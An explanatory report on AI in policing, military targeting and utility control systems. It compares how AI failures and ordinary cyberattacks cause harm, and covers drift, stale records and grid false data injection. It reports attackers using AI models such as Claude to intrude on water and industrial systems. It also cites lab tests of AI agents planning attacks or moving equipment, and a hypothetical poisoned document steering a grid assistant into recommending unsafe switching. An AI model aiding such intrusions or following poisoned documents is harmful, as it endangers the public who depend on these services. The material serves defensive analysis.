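# AI in policing, defence and infrastructure control: how its failures become safety failures, compared with ordinary cyber incidents

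## Background: AI inside systems that act

Police forces, armed forces and utilities now use artificial intelligence (AI) in operational systems, whose output leads to actions such as a dispatch, an arrest, a strike or a change in the flow through a pipe. The harm from an error depends heavily on the action that follows. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares a bank with a utility. A model that fails at the bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, which a phone call can usually clear up. A failure in the AI-enabled controls of a power or water company can leave a town without electricity or water until engineers restore the supply.

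Pendleton and colleagues note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They see the same pattern with AI, at higher stakes. They also raise a concern specific to AI: if it gradually replaces staff, fewer people will be available to step in when it goes wrong.

### The loop from sensor to action

Operational systems in all three sectors run the same loop. A camera, gauge or intelligence source provides information. Software or a person interprets it and recommends or decides what to do, and a person or machine acts. New information shows the result, and the loop starts again.

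AI mostly sits in the middle of this sequence. US law defines AI in much the same way, as a machine-based system that perceives an environment, abstracts what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to formulate options for information or action. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) builds on that definition. It is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

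Live facial recognition is the easiest case to follow because some police forces publish what happened at each step. Cameras film people in a street, software compares each face with a watchlist, and a likely match raises an alert. Officers then decide whether to stop the person and whether to make an arrest. According to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), a system in Manchester city centre checked 34,400 faces against a watchlist of 8,684 in under four and a half hours on 29 December 2025. It raised 11 alerts. Officers confirmed ten as correct, and the register lists the other as true but unconfirmed. The alerts led to three arrests and seven other outcomes. On 5 January 2026, the system raised eight alerts, all correct, which led to three arrests and five decisions to take no action.

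The register also shows how partial the last step of the loop can be. It has columns for false alerts but none for people on the watchlist who walked past unrecognised, who would be hard to count because a missed match produces no event. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes *errors of commission*, where a system acts inappropriately, from *errors of omission*, where it fails to act when it should. The Manchester data can reveal only errors of commission.

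In defence, the clearest example is the Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir supplies to the US military. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it merges separate data streams and intelligence for commanders and greatly speeds up choosing and attacking targets. The AI interprets data and makes recommendations, commanders decide, and weapons carry out their decisions. A damage assessment then informs the next decisions, if anyone can get a reliable view of the site.

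A utility might use AI for predictive maintenance. In an example from CISA and its partners, a model reads data from the plant but cannot change anything there. It recommends when to take equipment out of service, and engineers decide whether to follow the advice. If the model misses a fault, the machine may break down while in use. If it reports a fault that does not exist, the plant loses production unnecessarily. Here too the feedback is incomplete, because once engineers replace a part, they cannot find out whether it would have failed.

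### Information technology, operational technology and safety

Engineers divide a utility's computers into information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT handles business tasks such as billing, email, staff records and planning, while OT monitors and controls physical processes. CISA uses a definition of OT from NIST, the US standards institute, which covers programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Industrial control systems are the main example, but the definition also includes fire control, building management and the mechanisms that lock and unlock doors.

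Maven and facial recognition fall mostly outside that definition. They process information and show it to people, as IT systems do, but people use their output to fire weapons and make arrests. The broader term "operational system" is useful because it includes systems that can have physical consequences without being connected to a physical process.

Information security protects three properties, and the agencies again follow NIST in defining them:

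- **Confidentiality** means that authorised restrictions on access and disclosure hold, including those that protect privacy and trade secrets.
- **Integrity** means that nobody improperly alters or destroys information. It includes authenticity, and also non-repudiation, which stops a sender from later denying a message.
- **Availability** means timely and reliable access to information and to the systems that carry it.

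In an OT setting, safety means freedom from conditions that can kill or injure people, make workers ill, or damage equipment, property or the environment. *Functional safety*, an idea from IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, is the part of safety that depends on such systems operating correctly. For example, a controller that must open a relief valve when the pressure climbs too high is a functional safety device. If the valve stays shut when it should open, people near the tank are in danger whatever the cause of the failure.

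An attacker who breaks security can cause a safety failure, for instance by altering a sensor reading, but safety failures can also happen without an attacker. If a plant changes its process after engineers have trained a model on old data, the model will become less accurate (known as *drift*), even though nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything.

### What kind of AI, and how much it controls

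These sectors have long used automation. Utilities, for example, have used statistical forecasting and *ladder logic*, a way of programming industrial controllers with fixed rules. CISA and its partners count both as AI in the broad sense, but concentrate on three newer kinds of component, which bring more complicated safety and security problems.

*Predictive models* learn a relationship from data and return a number or a label, such as the likelihood that a pump will fail, tomorrow's demand for electricity, or how closely two faces match. Their output is narrow, and operators can often check it later against what happened.

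*Large language models* take a request in ordinary language and generate a reply. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can get different replies. This makes the models awkward to test with the methods of control engineering, where a given input should produce the same output every time.

*Agents* are software that can start actions on their own, such as running a program or changing a record. Many contain a language model, so the categories overlap.

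In a plant, predictive models typically run close to the machinery and language models run on the business side, sometimes using data exported from the OT network. A language model can still affect the machinery through people who act on its advice. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, describe a hypothetical assistant that advises electricity grid operators but does not control breakers itself. It reads engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices, and suggests what to do in an emergency. If an adversary corrupted one of those documents, the assistant might recommend an unsafe switching action that looks procedurally correct, and an operator who is short of time might carry it out.

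Thapa and colleagues call such general-purpose systems *frontier AI*, and distinguish them from *narrow AI* by their ability to adapt to context, reason across different sources and use outside tools. These abilities make an assistant useful in an emergency, but they also make its possible outputs much harder to list in advance than those of a model that only estimates the wear on a bearing.

Components also differ in how much authority they have. A *decision support system* ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person formally decides. Under *direct control*, the output changes the physical process without a person approving each step. Any of the three kinds of component could in principle be used in either way. A small predictive model inside an industrial controller might balance loads without human approval, while a far more capable language model might only write summaries.

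The difference matters mainly because of time. The nine agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can grow before operators notice them. But speed is also the best argument for direct control. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of load balancing in an electricity grid, where the system must respond within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each adjustment. They accept full automation there if engineers have built in safety limits and a *fallback*, a simpler mode the system can return to. For decisions with grave consequences, such as reconnecting parts of a network after a failure, they want a person to approve the action first.

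Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The term covers components whose failure or malfunction may endanger health, safety or property. The Act does not forbid fully automating these components, but it requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them.

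### Physical harm and decision harm

*Physical harm* means death, injury, damage or the loss of an essential service. *Decision harm* means harm that follows because a person or institution with power acted on a wrong output. If police arrest someone whom software mistook for a suspect, that person suffers decision harm even if nobody is injured.

The distinction is necessary because engineering guidance deals mostly with physical harm. CISA and its partners define AI risk by its effect on the safety, security or function of infrastructure, and explicitly leave fairness, bias and ethics to other documents. That boundary is sensible for a power station, but in policing it would exclude the most characteristic harm, in which an innocent person spends a night in a cell even though the cameras, network and database all work normally.

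Some failures belong to both categories. A strike on the wrong building, for example, starts as a bad decision and ends in deaths. When a failure belongs to only one category, decision harm is probably harder to count, because a blackout is obvious to everyone in it, while a wrongful stop may be known only to the person stopped and an officer who has no reason to report it.

### How far adoption has gone

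The largest figures come from the US military. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that Harper covered that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same event that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, meaning an established acquisition programme, by the end of the fiscal year. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

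Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so its 100,000 users may not all be choosing targets. The strike figure is less informative than the user count. It comes from Stanley, who is responsible for the Pentagon's AI and was speaking in its favour, and it does not show how many targets the software proposed, how many of its proposals officers rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong thing. General-purpose language models have spread further. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for them, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), but some may use it only for routine tasks such as editing memos.

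British police publish better data, at least on facial recognition. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), from London's Metropolitan Police, reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, and more than 1,400 in total. Over the year the cameras scanned more than three million faces with a false alert rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That is about ten false alerts. The rate is so low partly because it is a share of all faces scanned; as a share of alerts it would be higher. Eight in ten of the false alerts involved Black people. The force considers this imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample is so small.

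Police use of facial recognition is also moving from occasional deployments towards permanent equipment. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried out cameras on lampposts and other fixed structures in Croydon, south London, instead of its usual vans, and made 173 arrests, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Police in Sussex have scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all of which they say were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

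The evidence on American policing consists of examples rather than a national count. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments across the country that increasingly use AI to draft reports, analyse evidence and manage body camera recordings. In New Jersey, officers in several towns draft incident reports with AI, Trenton follows pedestrians and drivers with a growing network of AI cameras, and investigators in Cape May County have used AI to look for missed clues in a boy's disappearance decades ago (News From The States, *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations*, 2026).

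Figures on AI use are scarcest for utilities. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using it to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) adds facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. These examples don't show how many utilities let AI directly influence a physical process, which is the number that would matter most for safety.

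On 17 September 2026, New York's regulator opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) says companies must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether the models are classical machine learning or generative, with the first reports due within 60 days. It calls the requirement one of the first of its kind in the United States.

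Even a company that answers every question may leave out AI tools it does not know about. Thapa and colleagues warn of *shadow AI*, tools that employees use at work without approval or documentation, perhaps to troubleshoot a fault or write code. An inventory of approved tools would also not show what those tools have done. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did, or why.

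## How the harm differs from an ordinary cyber incident

People use "AI incident" for three kinds of event: an attacker uses AI, an attacker targets an AI system, or an AI system fails with no attacker involved. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) organised its 2024 safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners around these three categories, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances.

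Attackers may use AI against organisations that have none. In January 2026 an unidentified intruder broke into a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, with extensive help from AI tools. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes the case, which the security firm Dragos investigated.

An attack on an AI system targets the model or the information it relies on. In Thapa and colleagues' scenario, for example, a grid assistant recommends an unsafe switching action because someone has corrupted a document.

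DHS attributes failures without an attacker to deficiencies in how an organisation plans, structures, implements or runs an AI tool. CISA and its partners give two examples from operational technology (OT): process models that drift over time, and bypasses of safety processes.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If someone used AI to break into a water company, the company needs to close the route the intruder took, just as it would if they had broken in without AI. If the company's demand model has drifted, a firewall won't help. Some incidents will fall into more than one category, such as when an intruder uses AI to get into a network and then alters the data that trains the victim's own model.

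### Conventional attacks with physical effects

The history of conventional attacks shows that ordinary cyber incidents, like AI failures, can be dangerous.

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), several people operated the companies' circuit breakers remotely, attacking all three companies within 30 minutes of each other. They used ordinary remote access software and, the companies believe, genuine login details obtained beforehand. They also wiped computers, corrupted the firmware of communication devices at substations and scheduled the servers' backup power to disconnect, probably to slow the repair. Two months later the power was back, but the companies were still operating under constraints. The American investigators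 relied on interviews because they could not review the technical evidence independently. The US government updated the report in 2021 to attribute the attack to Russia.

A *safety instrumented system* is a set of controllers that shuts down a process in an emergency, so it is a clear example of functional safety. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a Russian government research institute broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017, moved through its IT and OT networks to the safety controllers, and installed malware known as Triton, which gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. If the plant had then entered a dangerous state, the controllers might not have shut it down, and people could have died. Bugs in the malware prevented that. Several controllers detected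 an anomaly, the plant automatically went into a safe state, and the subsequent investigation revealed the intruders.

An attack can also injure people without affecting industrial machinery. Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked it with *ransomware*, malware that locks an organisation's systems until it pays. By late September the two worst affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to provisional figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

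One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption caused by the ransomware attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that King's College Hospital's trust later found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. It also cites a Health Service Journal count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, and the harm was mostly low, but it was moderate in 14 cases and severe in one.

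Ransomware has disabled emergency dispatch too. An attack on 21 January 2024 took the dispatch system of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, fully offline, and staff needed nine days to restore its core functions (*Bucks County Restores Partial Functionality To Computer-Aided Dispatch System*, 2024). Until then, dispatchers wrote down call details with pen and paper and read them to crews over the radio. The county also had to restore its access to national and state police databases, but said it could take 911 calls throughout (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County's 911 computer system partially restored after ransomware attack*, 2024). Suisun City, a Californian community of about 30,000 people, declared an emergency after malware hit its 911 systems in August 2026 (TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency*, 2026).

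The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) has the newest count of attacks with physical effects: 57 in 2025, down from 76 in 2024, across manufacturing, heavy industry, building automation, transport and other industrial infrastructure. Many of the attacks in the report's data are ransomware attacks that reached only the victim's IT systems but still stopped its physical operations.

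In 2025, someone mis-operated a Norwegian dam for several hours, and a container ship, the MSC Antonia, ran aground in the Red Sea because a state was jamming GPS signals. Attackers also twice crippled the Russian systems that track animal products that year. Some meat plants kept working by switching to printed certificates, but others stopped for days because they had automated so thoroughly that they had no manual method to go back to.

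Peterson (2026), in *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, attributes most of the decline to ransomware, which caused 45 of the incidents in 2024 and 23 in 2025. Peterson considers the totals very small and largely unchanged since 2022. Ginter and colleagues expect them to rise again in 2026 and 2027, but Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells hardware protection for industrial networks, so the forecast deserves some caution. The count is more trustworthy, because the report lists every incident and opens with the fall in attacks, which does not help a security vendor's sales. However, it is certainly too low, since it includes only incidents that became public.

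"Nuisance" is therefore a poor description of conventional incidents in general. It fits a defaced website or an afternoon without online billing, but not every incident in which only money is lost. A very large theft can do vast harm, although money could in principle make up for it, which is not true of the death in London. The danger of an incident depends largely on whether anyone's safety relies on the affected service, and people's safety can rely on a blood-testing laboratory that uses no AI.

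### Attackers who use AI

AI can make these conventional attacks easier. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies warned in a joint advisory that hackers were targeting Siemens programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that run machinery) in critical US sectors. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* that the hackers were using AI.

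Researchers at the security firm Forescout found that Claude could help attackers develop exploits for controllers used by water utilities and other industries (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). The researchers accidentally destroyed some of their own hardware during the tests, and the model still needed significant human guidance, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026).

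Six weeks later, the consulting firm Booz Allen published a more worrying result. In its isolated laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

The security company Frenos tested only models' ability to plan, giving ten of them information about potential industrial targets and asking for the steps to reach a given objective. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models. Its researchers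 used a fairly simple setup and expect better tools to raise the scores.

These firms sell security services, and attacks are easier in a laboratory than in a working plant that somebody is defending. Planning an attack is also easier than causing a blackout. However, Sabin notes that industrial equipment can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack may disrupt it. A clumsy attacker with a good AI assistant is therefore still a problem. Ginter and colleagues' count ends in 2025, before any of these tests, so it cannot show whether attacks have since become more common.

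Defenders can use the same abilities. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, much faster than they could have otherwise. They aimed to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

When attackers use AI, they cause the same kinds of public harm as in ordinary cyber incidents. A blackout, for example, affects people in the same way whether a person or an AI model found how to break into the system. AI may change how often such attacks succeed and how quickly they unfold.

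### What changes when the AI itself fails

A failed AI system in a power station differs from a stolen customer database in two ways. It involves AI, and it happens in a power station, which is more dangerous than a database with or without AI. To separate these two differences, the table has a middle column for conventional attacks on operational systems.

| | Typical data or website incident | Conventional attack on an operational system | Operational AI failure |
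|---|---|---|---|
| **What it damages** | The secrecy of records, or access to a website | Usually access to a service, sometimes equipment or safety controls | The correctness of a decision or control action, and through it people, equipment or supply |
| **Time from fault to harm** | Minutes for an outage, months or years for misuse of stolen data | Minutes for a blackout, days or weeks for a delayed operation | Under a second with direct control, up to months if a person acts on the output later |
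| **Who bears it** | Customers and the organisation | People who depend on the service | People who depend on the service, or strangers such as a passer-by whom police stop |
| **Whether anyone notices** | Outages at once, thefts often late | Usually at once, because the service stops | Often late or never, because the system keeps running |
| **Whether anyone can undo it** | Backups and refunds repair much of it, but leaked data stays leaked | Service returns, but deaths and injuries remain | Supply returns, but nobody can reverse a death or give back a night in a cell |
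| **How engineers repair it** | Patches, new passwords, backups | The same, plus repairs to damaged equipment | Corrected data, retraining and new tests, with a fallback in the meantime |
| **How it comes to light** | Breach notification laws and shared catalogues of software flaws | Regulators, company statements and news | Mostly news, lawsuits and volunteer databases |

The two operational columns are similar in what people suffer, who suffers it and whether anyone can put it right, because these features come from the setting. AI makes a difference mainly in the remaining rows.

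The most important difference is whether anyone notices. When the dispatch system in Bucks County went offline, the dispatchers knew straight away that they had to switch to paper. A model that has drifted still returns answers in the usual format at the usual time, so nobody has a reason to switch to the fallback. This is a difference of degree, since Triton also sat on controllers that appeared to be working. Even the Synnovis attack, which was obvious from the start, caused a harm that became public only a year later. An AI failure can also be obvious if it shuts off a town's water, but the engineers may not suspect the model at first.

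Repair also differs. A patch for a software flaw has a clear target, because a given version either contains the flaw or does not, although patching a plant can be slow. Schneider Electric, which makes the safety controllers that Triton attacked, fixed the vulnerability in June 2018, ten months after the second attack. In 2022 the FBI warned that older, vulnerable versions were still in use.

Engineers can rarely find a faulty line of code in a trained model. They have to work out which data led to the error, gather better examples and train the model again. They must then retest cases that the old model got right, because retraining can change those too. Some AI failures are easier to fix. If a system correctly matched a face to a watchlist entry that should have expired, police can delete the entry without changing the model.

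The people harmed are also less able to opt out. A customer who dislikes a bank's security can move to another bank, but most households cannot choose their water company. Someone walking past a police camera did not choose the software and may not know it is there.

### A simple model of expected harm

A rough formula helps with comparing frequent small failures and rare large ones:

*expected harm = frequency × chance that an error reaches an action × severity*

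Frequency is the number of errors in a year. The chance of reaching an action is the share of those errors that people and automatic protections fail to stop. Severity is the average harm when an error gets through. An organisation with several kinds of error would calculate each kind separately and add the results.

Suppose a bank's fraud model wrongly flags 200,000 payments a year. Half the flags block a card, and each time the customer spends 20 minutes on the phone. The expected harm is 200,000 × 0.5 × ⅓ of an hour, or about 33,000 hours a year.

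Suppose that a water company lets a model control its pumps. Once every five years on average (0.2 times a year), the model makes an error that could cut off the supply. Operators and automatic limits catch three out of four of these errors, so each has a 0.25 chance of reaching the pumps. When one does, 100,000 households lose their water for a day, or 2.4 million household-hours. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.25 × 2.4 million, or 120,000 household-hours a year. That is more than three times the bank's total, even though the company has an outage only once in 20 years on average.

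The result reverses if the water company adds an independent controller that keeps the pumps within safe limits, so that only one serious error in a hundred gets through. The water company's expected harm falls to 0.2 × 0.01 × 2.4 million, or 4,800 hours a year, even though its model is as unreliable as before. The bank's false alerts now cause about seven times as much harm. With these invented numbers, the two companies do equal harm when about 7% of the water company's serious errors get past the protections.

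A wrong output is a nuisance if something reliably stops it, or if little harm follows when nothing does. A supplier's accuracy report is therefore not enough to judge a model's safety. Accuracy affects how often errors occur, but the chance of stopping an error and the harm it does if it gets through depend on where the buyer installs the model.

The formula has serious limits. It treats an hour on the phone as equal to an hour without water, which understates the harm of losing water. Choosing a common unit for lost time, wrongful arrests and deaths requires moral judgement as well as arithmetic. An average also hides how the harm is distributed. The bank's customers each lose 20 minutes, while in a day without water the worst harm may fall on a few people who are ill at home.

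The formula is easiest to use when errors occur more or less at random, but an attacker can look for the errors most likely to get through. An attacker can also disable the protections first, as the Triton attackers did when they took over the system meant to prevent an accident. Severity can also grow if a failure spreads to other systems.

Finally, the formula covers only harms that somebody has thought of. DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* uses NIST's definition of safety, which includes reducing both the probability of expected harms and "the possibility of unexpected harms." The latter matters most for general-purpose models, whose outputs are open-ended.

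### Why AI failures are hard to count

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones requires knowing how often operational AI fails, and no public source can provide that figure.

Counts of conventional incidents are far from perfect. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 11,497 cybersecurity incidents worldwide in about 18 months and a dataset with 77,623 attack records from 14 months. Much of the gap presumably comes from differences in what each counted as an attack. Software flaws are easier to count because security researchers give each one an identifier in a shared catalogue, and anyone with the same version of the program can usually check that the flaw is there.

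The nearest equivalent for AI, the AI Vulnerability Database, is small. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities in its public listings, all from 2022 and 2023, along with ten reports of concrete cases. The database concentrates on weaknesses that arise while developers are building a model, and does not currently cover deployment or operation, when an output can lead to an arrest or open a valve.

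The AI Incident Database, a community project that collects reports of harm and near-harm, held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports by March 2026. Nearly every entry gives the date, what happened, who allegedly deployed the system and who was harmed. Contributors can also record the sector, the type of harm, how the system failed and whether an attacker intended it, but most leave these fields empty, so nobody can reliably use the database to separate attacks on AI systems from failures without an attacker.

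Some failures never qualify as incidents because nobody can establish the cause. Krawczyk and colleagues review several classification schemes, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that counts an event as an AI harm only if the harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to decision support. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator has to separate the software's suggestion from the officer's judgement. After a strike such as the one at Minab in Iran, the underlying intelligence record may also be a cause, and the evidence may be secret.

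Databases can also include events that did no harm to the public. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on the Forescout experiment, a laboratory test that affected only the researchers' own equipment. The entry describes this accurately, and the test is worth recording as a warning. But a count of the monitor's entries would include the test and miss a wrongful stop that never reached the news.

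The count of physical attacks by Ginter and colleagues has the opposite gap, because it includes only deliberate attacks and excludes mistakes, equipment failures and software failures. If a drifted model cut off a town's water, the outage could not appear in their data, though an equally long one caused by an intruder could. They also exclude hospitals, because hospitals defend themselves differently from industrial sites, so an attack like the one on Synnovis would not count. These rules suit a report for industrial security teams, but they mean that its 57 cases cannot serve as a baseline for comparing AI failures with cyberattacks.

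None of these collections records how often AI systems worked properly. The Metropolitan Police's count of false alerts can be turned into an error rate because the force also published the number of faces it scanned. With 1,366 incidents and no figure for total use, a rise could mean that AI has become less reliable, that more organisations use it or that journalists have become more interested. Nor does a low count in one sector show that its systems are reliable, especially where the people affected do not know that software played a part.

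Compulsory reporting would help only if organisations kept the records investigators would need: the input, the model's version and output, what the operator did and what happened next. If Wilden's expert is right, most utilities lack such records and could not report a failure properly even if the law required it.

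## Stale, drifting and manipulated inputs

A model can work as designed and still give a dangerous output if its input is wrong. For example, police may arrest a man because facial recognition correctly matched him to a warrant that a court had cancelled the week before.

Inputs go wrong in four main ways. Three can happen without an attacker: records fall out of date, conditions drift from those in the training data, and sensors fail. In the fourth, people deceive the system.

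### Records that are out of date

A stale record was correct when entered, but the thing it describes has since changed. A court may have withdrawn the warrant, engineers may have replaced the valve, or a building may have new occupants, as may have been the case at Minab. The record still passes the checks that information security relies on, because it has the right format, an authorised person entered it and nobody has tampered with it.

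A facial recognition score can't show that a watchlist entry is out of date, because it measures how alike two faces are, not whether the police still want the person. Copying the watchlist makes the problem worse. If a force exports its watchlist in the morning and a court cancels a warrant at noon, the copy in the camera van may still list the person after the central database has been corrected.

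Electricity grids have this problem too. Control centre software needs an accurate map of which lines and equipment are connected, and those connections change often because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages. If engineers disconnect a line and nobody updates the map, the software will calculate power flows as if the line were still connected. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, note that in many modern grids the mathematical model of the system is partly unknown, outdated or changing.

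A stale record can also cause more errors after the first. In the hypothetical case of the grid assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action, Thapa and colleagues add that other tools and automated workflows may reuse the same stale or incorrect information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

Putting an expiry date on every record is an easy partial remedy for stale data, but it misses recent records whose subject has changed since they were made.

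### Drift after the process or environment changes

Drift can make a model wrong even when every reading is current and accurate. Suppose a model has learned how much a pump vibrates when its bearings wear out. If the plant then starts running its pumps faster, healthy pumps vibrate more and the model flags them as worn. If the plant slowed its pumps down instead, the model might miss real wear.

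Standard tests can hide how much accuracy a model will lose. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) trained a model to distinguish normal grid operation from five kinds of cyberattack. They cut recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements into 1,529 half-second windows and scored the model from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

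When the researchers shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, the model scored 0.96. Shuffling inflated the score because neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so many test windows had a close copy in the training set. Keeping blocks of time together lowered the score to 0.93. When the researchers trained the model only on earlier windows and tested it on later ones, it averaged 0.88 over eight tests and scored 0.80 in a single test on the last quarter of the data. Scores tended to fall in the later tests even though the model had more training data by then, which suggests that drift was the cause.

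Four other types of model also did worse on later data, with scores falling by between 0.05 and 0.12. A buyer who compared suppliers on shuffled tests would have chosen the model that fell furthest, because it had the best shuffled score, 0.99.

These figures do not show how quickly a model would drift in a working plant. Each recording lasted only minutes, and each type of attack came from a separate recording, so the models may have partly learned to tell the recordings apart. But the same testing flaw could affect any model that learns from a continuous stream of sensor data.

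AI can also cause the drift. Li and colleagues warn that as utilities use AI for forecasting and dispatch, it may change how the grid operates, and models based on how it operated before will then fit less well.

A crisis is the extreme case, since conditions may be unlike anything in the training data. Sharma and Pursiainen write that AI systems in truly novel conditions may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. Operators are therefore most likely to get bad advice during a crisis, when they have the least time to check it.

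CISA and its partners recommend setting safe operating bounds for equipment and watching for unusual model outputs, such as a strange prediction of when a machine will need downtime. Watching outputs can reveal drift if it makes the predictions unusual. But a model that gradually underestimates wear may keep producing ordinary predictions, and engineers may find the error only when they compare those predictions with what happened to the machines.

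### Sensor faults

A dead sensor is relatively easy to handle because software can detect that the readings have stopped. A sensor that sticks or slowly loses its calibration is more dangerous because it keeps returning plausible numbers. If a gauge sticks at 60% while a tank fills, a controller that relies on it will keep the pump running until the tank overflows.

A simple controller with fixed rules would make the same mistake, so AI is not the cause. A learned model could do better if it detected that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the flow through the inlet pipe. It could also do worse, by combining the bad reading with dozens of good ones into a recommendation that nobody can trace back to the gauge. Its performance depends heavily on whether its training data included faulty sensors. CISA and its partners warn that good sensor data are hard to collect, especially across scattered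 sites, and that rare safety-related cases are hard to capture.

Mobile robots, which utilities use for inspections, can turn a brief error into a lasting one. Sharma and Pursiainen describe robots that map an unfamiliar place while tracking their own position on the map, by matching the landmarks they detect with those they recorded earlier. A wrong match can badly distort both the map and the robot's estimate of its position. The robot then uses the distorted map to interpret later, accurate readings.

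Dust, fog, rain and darkness can make cameras unreliable without breaking them. Bad conditions also affect image recognition in military systems such as Maven. Laser scanners and radar help robots navigate when visibility is poor.

The usual way to catch a faulty sensor is to compare its readings with those of other sensors. Grid operators have long done this mathematically. Such comparisons work well against accidental faults, but an attacker can defeat them.

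### False data injection

A control centre uses *state estimation* to work out the condition of the whole grid from a limited set of imperfect meters. In a common simplified version, the state consists of the voltage angles at the grid's connection points, called buses. Differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line. The basic equation is:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the unknown state, and *e* is the meters' error. *H*, a table of numbers derived from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, converts any state into the readings it should produce.

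The software estimates the state, *x̂*, that best fits the readings, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then calculates the *residual*, *z* − *Hx̂*, the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the software warns of bad data. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but gives more false alarms.

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same flow and read 100 and 102. The best estimate is their average, 101, which is 1 away from each reading. The table shows what happens when someone adds 20 to one reading or to both.

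| | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest readings** | 100 and 102 | 101 | −1 and +1 |
| **20 added to the first meter** | 120 and 102 | 111 | +9 and −9 |
| **20 added to both meters** | 120 and 122 | 121 | −1 and +1 |

Changing the first meter's reading alone increases the size of the residuals from 1 to 9, which should trigger a warning. Two meters aren't enough to identify which reading is wrong, but a third could make that possible. Changing both readings moves the estimate by 20 but isn't detected, because the difference between them, and so the residuals, stay the same.

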